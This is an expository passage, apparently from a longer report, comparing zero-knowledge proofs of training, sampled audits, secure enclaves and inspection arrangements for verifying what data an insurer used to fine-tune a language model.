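Kaizen, published in 2024 by Abbaszadeh, Pappas, Katz and Papadopoulos, was an early proof of training for deep networks. It proves full steps of gradient descent, including backpropagation, which computes the gradients. According to Liang and colleagues, one step for an image network with 10.1 million parameters took 882 seconds to prove, and the proof was 1.6 MB and took 130 milliseconds to check. At that speed, proving 3,125 steps would take 32 days for a network a hundred times smaller than a small language model. In the same comparison, ZkAudit, the system for answering later questions about the committed data, took 328 seconds per step on an image network with 3.5 million parameters.

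The best comparison for the insurer is *VeriLoRA* (February 2026), in which Liao, Wang and colleagues proved single fine-tuning steps for six named language models and released their code. They also trained adapters, though only on one type of weight matrix, and with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW. On one GPU, proving a step with a single example took between 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. The company must also commit to the model's weights, which took 156 to 554 seconds, but it could do this once for the frozen weights and reuse the result.

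Liao and colleagues describe their proofs as about 1,000 times slower than ordinary training. But their figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, which took 0.89 seconds per ordinary training step, imply that the proofs are 137 times slower.

If the work grows in proportion to the number of examples, the insurer's 200,000 would take

200,000 × 122 s ≈ 282 days

on one GPU for the smallest of these models, and 577 days for the slowest. A hundred GPUs would need three to six days, and the bill at $2 per GPU-hour would be roughly $14,000 to $28,000. That is over a hundred times the $124 calculated from Akgül and colleagues' times, though a regulated company could still afford it for an important model. Checking would also need work. At 1.9 seconds per example, the auditor would be busy for more than four days, unless someone added a way to combine the proofs.

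VeriLoRA keeps the training example hidden and proves that some example produced the update, but it doesn't prove that the example came from a declared list, which the insurer needs. A company could therefore run the protocol on scraped text and pass. Adding a proof of membership should take little computation, because a 2,048-token example needs only about 92 Poseidon hashes for its leaf and path.

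Anyone who builds on VeriLoRA should also check one of its tests, which, as printed, accepts wrong products. To prove that C is the product of A and B, the company shows that C + αAB is in a public table, where α is a random number chosen by the auditor. The table contains every value of c + αab for which c = ab. Since a and b can be any numbers in the proof system's arithmetic, the table contains every possible number, including those produced by a wrong C. The test works only if the table covers a limited range of values.

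Melissaris and colleagues prove the most about the data, but for XGBoost, a much simpler kind of model. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and banks use it widely for tables of customer data. Every tree uses the whole committed dataset, so the company doesn't have to prove that it drew batches at random.

Their proof also avoids repeating the training, which sorts the examples down each tree from the root. The proof starts from the finished tree, finds the leaf each example reaches, adds up the gradients from the leaves to the root, and checks that no other split would have scored better. This lets the company prove many trees in parallel.

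On one processor thread, the proof for 100 trees took 19 minutes on a dataset of 569 breast cancer cases and 53 minutes on a much larger forest cover dataset. The number of rows had little effect on proof time, but doubling the number of trees doubled it. The company and auditor exchange 52 to 154 GB of messages live, so the proof leaves no file that a second auditor could check later.

Melissaris and colleagues use a safer way to handle rounding than allowing a tolerance. They define a version of XGBoost that uses only fixed-point numbers, so each dataset has exactly one correct model, and its accuracy stays within 1% of the ordinary version's. They also fix a flaw in earlier proofs that compare two numbers by subtracting one from the other and reading the sign from the first binary digit of the result. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, 000 and 111 both represent zero, because 111 is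 7 in binary and 7 divided by 7 leaves no remainder. A cheating company could write zero as 111 and claim that it was negative, making two equal numbers appear unequal. The repaired proof forces the first digit of zero to be 0.

A related idea is to prove a property of the finished model and ignore how the company reached it. The 2025 paper *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* does this for problems whose error surface has a single lowest point, as Bell and colleagues do for private training. In the one-weight model with the examples x = 2, y = 4 and x = 1, y = 3, the gradient over both is

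2(2w − 4) + (w − 3) = 5w − 11

The best weight is therefore 2.2. If the company's weight is 2.21, the gradient is 0.05, and dividing by the slope of 5 shows that the weight is 0.01 from the best one. The proof needs only one gradient over the committed data, however many steps the company took. Forbidden data might have influenced those steps, but it can hardly have changed the final weight. Like Bell and colleagues' method, this shortcut doesn't work for a language model.

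Liang and colleagues' system from October 2026, which proves a model's score on the auditor's text, also leaves the training and its data out of the proof, so the proving time doesn't grow with the length of training. The same is true of Anthropic's FlashProve, which proves inference. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. These figures are sums of separately measured times for operations on made-up numbers, not timings of a complete proof.

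| System | Model tested | Time to prove | Proof size | What it proves about the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image network, 10.1 million parameters | 15 minutes per step | 1.6 MB | A committed dataset produced the updates |
| ZkAudit | Image network, 3.5 million parameters | 5.5 minutes per step | 9 KB | The same, with answers to later questions |
| Akgül and colleagues | Language model of unstated size | 12–40 s per step of 64 examples | 4.1 MB per run | Hidden examples are listed and within limits, if the tolerance is tight enough |
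| Liao and colleagues | Language models, 3–13 billion parameters | 2–4 minutes per example | Not reported | Some hidden example produced the update |
| Melissaris and colleagues | 100 decision trees | 19–53 minutes per run | 52–154 GB of messages | The whole committed dataset produced the model |
| Liang and colleagues | Language models, up to 13 billion parameters | 16–131 s per score (estimated) | About 17–20 MB at 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | Nothing about the training data |

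### Checking a sample of a very large run

Proving every step is impractical for the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one step for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. At that price, proving 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, while the run itself costs about $100 million. In June 2026, they proposed checking a random sample of the run instead.

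1. Before training, the company commits to a full description of the procedure, the starting weights and the dataset.
2. During training, it hashes six intermediate results in every layer at every step and publishes the roots in a chain.
3. A device on the network hashes the messages that pass between the company's machines. In the stronger version of the proposal, the auditor owns this device.
4. After the record is frozen, the auditor reveals a seed that it committed to beforehand. The seed selects steps, layers and individual numbers. The company repeats those steps and proves that the selected numbers are correct.

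The network device provides outside evidence because the company produces everything else and could otherwise invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The device can't see traffic inside a machine, so it would record nothing if the insurer fine-tuned its model on a single server. An insurer that proves every step needs the outside evidence less, since its chain of proofs already connects the public starting weights to the released ones.

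The auditor would check 4,605 numbers in each selected result. If 1% of the numbers were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

This is strong protection against widespread errors in a step the auditor has selected. But the proposed plan includes only ten full-step checks in 100,000 steps, and 10,600 smaller checks, at a total cost of $326,000. If the company cheated in 1,000 steps, the ten full checks would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

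Undeclared data needs its own check, because a company can do the arithmetic correctly on forbidden text. The auditor opens the inputs at Q random positions and tests whether they are on the committed list. If the company secretly used α times as much data as it declared, the chance of detection is

1 − α^(−Q)

An auditor would need seven openings to catch, with 99% probability, a company that had doubled its data, and 49 to catch one that had added a tenth. By the same formula, catching an addition of 1% takes 463 openings. If the insurer added 20 scraped articles to its 200,000 examples, the auditor would need about 46,000. Sampling can rule out large hidden additions with few openings, but showing that nothing else was used requires a proof of every step.

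In Akgül and colleagues' tests with 200 simulated organisations, checking 10% of the steps detected planted tampering with more than 99% probability within two rounds. The same limit applies here, because a single altered step would escape such a check nine times out of ten, and the chance of detection reaches 99% only when at least 44 steps are altered.

Running counters fit sampled checking only in some cases. For computation, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use

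F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ the declared maximum

where F_step is the number of operations in a step. The committed description of the model fixes this number, so an auditor who knows how many steps there were can trust the total without a proof of each one. The number of medical items varies from batch to batch. If nobody proves the unsampled batches, the company can understate their medical items, so the insurer's quota still needs a counter in every step.

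For content, the proposal uses a public classifier. The company commits to the classifier along with the data, proves the classifier's verdict on a random sample of hidden documents, and reports the share that it flags. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the sample size. For a margin of t and an error probability of δ, it is

n = ln(1/δ) / (2t²)

With a margin of one percentage point and an error probability of one in a million,

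n = ln(1,000,000) / (2 · 0.01²) = 13.8155 / 0.0002 ≈ 69,078

If the classifier flags 3.9% of such a sample, the company can state that it would flag less than 4.9% of the whole dataset. The sample size is the same for a dataset with billions of documents, but 69,000 is a tiny fraction of that dataset and over a third of the insurer's list.

A sharper bound requires fewer documents when the share is small, because small shares vary less from sample to sample. At the same error probability, about 12,300 documents are enough to show that a share is below 5% when the sample has 4%. This could still be slow with a large classifier. Liang and colleagues estimate 41 seconds for 512 tokens and a model with 1.3 billion parameters. At that rate, 12,300 verdicts would take nearly six days on one GPU, and 69,078 would take 33 days. A small classifier would be much faster.

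If the classifier is published before the company commits to its data, the company can reword documents until the classifier stops flagging them. The auditor should therefore be able to choose a second classifier after the commitment, as with ZkAudit.

Most of the proposal's figures are estimates, including the proving times, the costs of the checks and the 36 months to a deployable prototype. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mainly measured how much training slows when it is made exactly repeatable. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs don't always add in the same order, and forcing them to do so slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048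 tokens and by 8.2% with sequences of 8,192. They also found that this restriction reduced the bandwidth of one common operation for exchanging data between GPUs by at least 64%.

Zero-knowledge proofs of backpropagation have been demonstrated for models with more than a million parameters. Kaizen proved it for a model with 10.1 million, and VeriLoRA proves the backward pass for models with up to 13 billion, although only the adapters change there. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues state at one point that nobody has demonstrated such a proof with a million parameters or more, which is too broad, since their own survey of earlier work describes VeriLoRA. Elsewhere in the paper they say more narrowly that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the exact floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use, and this is consistent with both systems.

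They call this the riskiest part of their plan and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. The insurer can avoid the problem by defining its fine-tuning in fixed-point arithmetic from the start, as Melissaris and colleagues did for decision trees, and releasing the resulting model.

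## How much to hide and what an auditor loses

An insurer that can afford the proofs still has to decide how much to hide. It could let an inspector read all 200,000 examples, or show the regulator only that the run stayed within its limits. The table compares these two arrangements with four others.

| Arrangement | Who learns what | Whom the auditor must trust | What the auditor would probably catch | What the auditor could miss |
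|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inspection under confidentiality | The inspector can read everything; others see only the report | The public must trust the inspector's honesty, skill and security | False labels, unexpected content, altered steps, wrong counts | Whatever the inspector overlooks or conceals |
| Public sampling with visible paths | Anyone can see which entries each batch used, but not their text | The proof system and the people who vouch for the labels | Unlisted examples, hand-picked batches, heavy repetition | False labels and unexpected content |
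| Mixed windows | Anyone can see the entries in the opened windows | The same | The same, with an outside check on part of the run | The same, plus a doctored window if the proof software has a flaw |
| Private sampling with opened counts | The regulator learns the chosen totals | The same, with more weight on the proof software | Unlisted examples, steered batches, broken limits | False labels, unexpected content, categories without a counter |
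| Private sampling with limits only | The regulator learns that the limits held | The same | The same | The same, plus totals that clash with outside records |
| Secure hardware | Whoever receives the program's output learns that output | The chip maker, the program's authors and whoever can touch the machine | A changed program and breaches of any rule it checks | False labels, unexpected content, a break-in to the hardware |

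### What the auditor can see

Under full inspection, the inspector can repeat the training as well as read the data. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes an audit of this kind for fine-tuning with adapters. The company commits to a record of every step and regularly saves the complete state of the run, including the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data. Once the records are final, some steps are chosen at random. The auditor restores the last saved state before each one and repeats the training from there. An exact match leaves no tolerance for a company to exploit, and in separate tests the researchers reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

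If the auditor repeats ten of 200 steps, the chance of selecting at least one false step is 5% if one is false, 23% if five are and 41% if ten are. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by favouring steps with unusual losses or weight changes. The unusual steps included nine of 15 with an altered learning rate, but only one of 15 skipped updates. The targeted audit took 49% and 67% less time than a uniform one for two altered learning rates, but 38% more for skipped updates. The researchers set the sample sizes using their knowledge of the planted errors, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

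The insurer's run is small enough to repeat in full. At the 0.89 seconds per ordinary training step that Liao and colleagues reported for their smallest model, 200,000 single-example steps would take about two days on one GPU, compared with 282 days for the proofs. The main drawback of full inspection is therefore the loss of confidentiality. Repeating the run doesn't reveal bad data, because the same bad examples produce the same model. Someone has to read the examples. At three minutes each, reading them all would take one person about five years of full-time work, so even an inspector with access to everything will read a sample and search the rest.

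Public sampling lets outsiders check the training run without anyone's permission. With mixed windows, they can do this for only part of the run, and a single doctored window will usually not be opened.

Under private sampling, an opened total is more useful to a regulator than a proof that a limit held, because the regulator can compare the total with other records. Suppose the hospitals' invoices show 9,900 records delivered, and the insurer says it trained on all of them once. If the opened total is 9,700, the regulator can ask about the other 200 records, which may carry another tag. A proof that the total was at most 10,000 would not reveal this gap.

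### Secure hardware

The insurer could instead run the training in an enclave. Allen and colleagues explain that an enclave can keep the data secret and show which program ran. The program can use ordinary arithmetic, so the insurer avoids the long proving times and the fixed-point version of training. If the program checks the Merkle paths, draws the batches and counts the medical items, its signed output covers the same claims as the proofs.

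The evidence is only as reliable as the hardware, and the insurer keeps the machine in its own building. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) ruled out enclaves for their own system because of side-channel attacks. They also saw the need for everyone involved to have the equipment as a practical obstacle. Most available enclaves run on ordinary processors, which are too slow for training large models.

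Akgül and colleagues argue that enclaves alone can't settle disputes about which data a company used. That seems too strong if the whole training program runs inside an enclave and checks every path. Still, they sensibly suggest using hardware to control access to the data and settings, and proofs to check the calculations. Neither method can establish that the original data is true.

### Estimating a share from the model

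A regulator could try to work out the share of medical text from the finished model, without a proof of training. Duddu and colleagues tested this on small networks, with shares such as the proportion of women in census data. The auditor trains 1,000 models on data with known shares, then trains a classifier to recognise the required share from the weights in a model's first layer. The auditor needs data from the same population and full access to the company's model.

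The table shows how often the classifier was wrong. For the middle column, the researchers set it to accept 5% of models that did not meet the requirement. For the last column, they set it to reject 5% of models that did.

| Required share | Compliant models rejected | Non-compliant models accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% white people in census data | 0% | 0% |
| 50% white people in census data (40–60% allowed) | 90% | 85% |
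| 50% women in census data (40–60% allowed) | 87% | 77% |
| 50% female patients in hand X-rays (40–60% allowed) | 47% | 35% |
| 20% female patients in hand X-rays (20–30% allowed) | 4% | 4% |

The shares in these tests were ten percentage points apart, so we don't know whether the method could tell 4% medical text from 6%. A company can also cheat by making small changes to the model's first layer. On a network trained on a graph of citations between papers, this fooled the classifier every time. Training the classifier on examples of the attack stopped this for that network, but up to 35% of altered models trained on census data still passed. Duddu and colleagues nevertheless consider the method robust.

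Their exact alternative is secure computation, in which several parties calculate with data that none of them can read. The company splits every number into two random-looking parts and sends each part to a different server. For example, if the arithmetic wraps around at 100, it can split 7 into 62 and 45, which add up to 107 and wrap around to 7. The servers then calculate the share and train the model together. The result is exact if both servers follow the protocol, and the data stays secret if they never pool their parts. Checking the share took little communication, but training even these small networks took 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 GB of traffic.

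The hybrid uses the classifier first and secure computation only where needed. In one version, the auditor sets the classifier to accept 5% of false claims and lets rejected companies appeal to secure computation, which is exact. Every honest company that appeals then passes, but the classifier still accepts 5% of false claims. The savings depend on how often the classifier rejects honest companies. Only 4% of them would need to appeal for the 20% share of female patients, but 90% would for the 50% share of white people, so the auditor would save little in that case.

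In the other version, the classifier rejects few honest companies, and the auditor spot-checks a random sample of those the classifier accepts. If 20 of 100 accepted companies are cheating, checking 50 at random will catch about 10. If the insurer is proving its training anyway, it has little use for either version, because the counters give an exact answer with far less work.

### Problems that no rule covers

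Suppose 400 of the insurer's medical letters concern a treatment for back pain, and the answer in every one is to reject the claim, because a former manager wanted such claims turned down. The letters have accurate labels, the batches follow the seed and the counts are within their limits, so every proof passes. Someone who read a dozen of these letters would ask why all the claims were rejected. The proofs don't reveal this pattern to an auditor, because they only check written rules and no rule covers back pain.

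The auditor loses the chance to notice something that nobody was looking for. *Holding Secrets Accountable* similarly argues that checks chosen before a model goes into use cover known problems, but nobody can list all the ways a machine-learning system might go wrong. A company can also prepare for questions it knows in advance. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found that a valid proof about test data the company already knew may not hold for fresh data, and that six of nine recent schemes were at least partly exposed to this.

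Hiding the data also prevents outsiders from repeating the training run. With open data, a researcher could retrain the model without the 400 letters to see whether it still rejected claims for back pain, and others could check the result. A proof shows that the company performed one particular calculation, but it doesn't let outsiders try a different one.

### Asking questions after the run

The company still has the data, so an auditor can ask new questions later. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system designed for such questions. Once the company has proved that the committed weights came from training on the committed data, anyone can ask questions about either, and the company publishes each answer with a proof.

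| Audit | What the company had to prove | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship, to within 5 percentage points | Where a film ranks in a recommender system, from 600 samples | $0.42 |
| Censorship, to within 1 percentage point | The same, from 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Copyright or demographics | A comparison or classification of each of 1,020 training images | $108 |
| Effect of a change | Two training runs of the recommender system and the difference between them | $8,456 |

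The sample sizes match a confidence level of 90%, since Hoeffding's inequality gives ln(2/0.1)/(2 · 0.05²) ≈ 600. The copyright audit cost about 11 cents per image. At that rate, auditing the insurer's 200,000 examples would cost about $21,000, though running a language model on each text would probably cost more than running a small image network. The last audit in the table partly replaces outside experiments. For the insurer, it would mean training again without the 400 letters and proving that run too.

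Someone has to suspect a problem before asking the right question. *Holding Secrets Accountable* gives that role partly to customers. Its system, Arc, is for organisations that train a model together using secure computation. With each prediction, the customer gets a 720-byte receipt that refers to the committed data and model. If the model rejects a customer's claim, the customer can later request an audit of that prediction, for example to find out which training examples influenced it most.

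The organisations have to use their original data in such an audit, and Arc has an efficient way to check this. It treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial. If the data is 3, 1, 4, the polynomial is

3z + z² + 4z³

and its value at z = 2 is 42. If the owner replaces the 1 with a 2, the value becomes 46. The parties pick z at random after the owner has committed, so changed data will almost certainly give a different value. The owner adds a random number before anyone sees the result, because even the 42 would reveal something about the data. In the researchers' least demanding security setting, these checks and the new commitments added 11 minutes to an estimated 5.4 days of training for a language model with 85 million parameters.

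A question asked later could be "Show me entry 5", which is also a function of the data, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that a company may refuse such a request. Arc allows only functions from an approved list, so the auditor is again limited to fixed questions, and if the company controls the list, it can leave out the awkward ones. It would be better to let the regulator write the questions within a form agreed in the manifest, such as counts above the minimum group size. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues add that their system does not prevent data poisoning, and that the auditor needs separate evidence that the data is valid.

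### Letting someone read the examples

A sworn inspector who opens random leaves can notice problems that no rule mentions. With 300 leaves, the chance of seeing at least one affected example is 95% if the problem affects 1% of the examples, as with false labels, and 26% if it affects 0.1%. The inspector also has to recognise the problem. If they recognise it in only half of the affected examples they open, the 95% falls to 78%.

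*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) suggests a way to choose more promising examples without showing them to the auditor. The owner of a set of images runs the trained model on them and sends the auditor statistics from several of its inner layers. Across 11 tests, these statistics ranked a wrongly labelled image above a correctly labelled one about 96% of the time. Using the final layer alone, the figure was only 65% by the end of training, because the model had learned the wrong labels. The method is designed to find wrong answers in the training data, so it might flag a letter with the wrong yes or no, but it would not directly find a false "medical" tag, which the insurer's model never learns to predict. A dishonest company could also send false statistics unless it had to prove they were correct.

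A court can go further and order the company to open some or all of the leaves to the parties' experts. The commitments make such an order more effective, because the experts can check each text against the filed root, so the company can't pass off an edited copy. But someone must first persuade the court that there is something to look for, and a proof that reveals nothing provides no evidence of that. The order also comes too late if the company has deleted the records or lost the salts. The manifest should therefore specify who keeps the records and salts, for how long, and that an unexplained loss counts as a failed audit.

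### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Developers have good reasons for secrecy. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that an outside auditor needs rare expertise, strong security and access to trade secrets, and that the two sides often can't agree on anyone suitable. Many of the secrets belong to other people. A patient whose letter leaks can't make it private again, and every inspector with a copy gives thieves another place to steal it from. For a narrow question, a proof over the whole collection is more reliable than the opinion of someone who read a few hundred letters.

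A weaker reason for hiding training data is fear of lawsuits. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, says that copyright lawsuits have encouraged developers to keep their datasets opaque. An honest company may well suffer for disclosing more than its rivals, but a regulator has no reason to protect a company from valid claims.

Orr's main criticism applies to detailed disclosure as well as vague disclosure. He argues that a dataset's contents reveal little about why they were included, and that those reasons determine whose data a company includes and whose interests it protects. For example, the large developers do not explain how their web crawlers choose pages. Research he cites suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sources from institutions. Companies write their documentation after making these decisions and present improvised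 decisions as a tidy story, which hides the points at which someone could have objected.

This is a serious objection to the insurer's proofs. They can show that medical text stayed below 5%, but not why the limit was 5%, why the company chose one hospital over another, or who set the classifier's cut-off. A flawless proof may even discourage people from asking. The same cryptography could help with the problem Orr describes. If the company hashes each decision and its reasons when it makes them, and files the hashes in the public log, it can't change that record later. It could still record a false reason, but it would have to do so before it knew which decisions would cause trouble.

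The two arguments mostly concern different information. Developers have a strong case for hiding patients' letters and licensed articles, but a much weaker one for hiding who approved the medical limit and why.

### A choice for the insurer

For the collection of licensed and medical text, a reasonable division would be as follows.

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Public | Manifest, reasons for the limits, names of the sources, order of training, proofs |
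| Private | Texts, answers, labels, salts and intermediate weights |
| Counted | Medical items and tokens, and items from each publisher |
| Inspectable | Random leaves, the full record of decisions, and further leaves by order of a regulator or court |

The insurer should train in one full pass over its list, in an order that anyone can compute from a beacon value published after the filing. Because a full pass uses every entry once, there is little to hide, and publishing the order lets outsiders check the shuffle without relying on a private sampler. If the insurer later repeats some sources more than others, it should hide the entry numbers for that run.

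The public gets a proof that the run used at most 10,000 medical items, and another that it stayed within the token limit. The regulator also gets the exact medical total, once, to compare with the hospitals' delivery records. Each publisher gets the total for its own articles, which it can compare with its licence. If the run makes one full pass over the list, these totals must equal the number of matching labels on it, so the running counters also serve as a check on the software.

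**Medical leaves.** A doctor bound by confidentiality reads 300 random medical examples, looking for false labels and anything else odd. The doctor needs the entry numbers of all the medical leaves to draw the sample, and the regulator's exact total shows whether the company's list of them is the right length. If the company replaced the 400 letters about back pain on the list with other entries, the sample would almost certainly include some of the substitutes, and their tags would reveal the swap. If it left the letters in, the sample would include about 12 of them, whereas a draw of 300 from the whole collection would include fewer than one on average.

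**Other leaves.** The medical count is too low if the company hid medical letters under other tags. Suppose it hid 500 among the 190,000 remaining examples. An auditor who read 300 of those examples would have a 55% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 1,140. Including the medical sample, one person would then see 1,440 examples, or 0.7% of the collection, in less than two weeks at three minutes each.

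The regulator can improve the odds by choosing a second medical classifier after the filing and having the insurer run it over all the examples in a secure hardware enclave. The doctor then reads the letters it flags. An enclave suits this job because the count doesn't depend on it. If someone breaks into the enclave, the doctor may miss some leads, but the proofs and the random sample are unaffected.

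An independent custodian keeps an encrypted copy of the texts and salts while the model is in use and for a fixed period afterwards. When a patient has a right to have a letter erased, the custodian deletes it and logs the entry number and date. If a court later asks for that entry, the court can use the log to tell a lawful deletion from a refusal.
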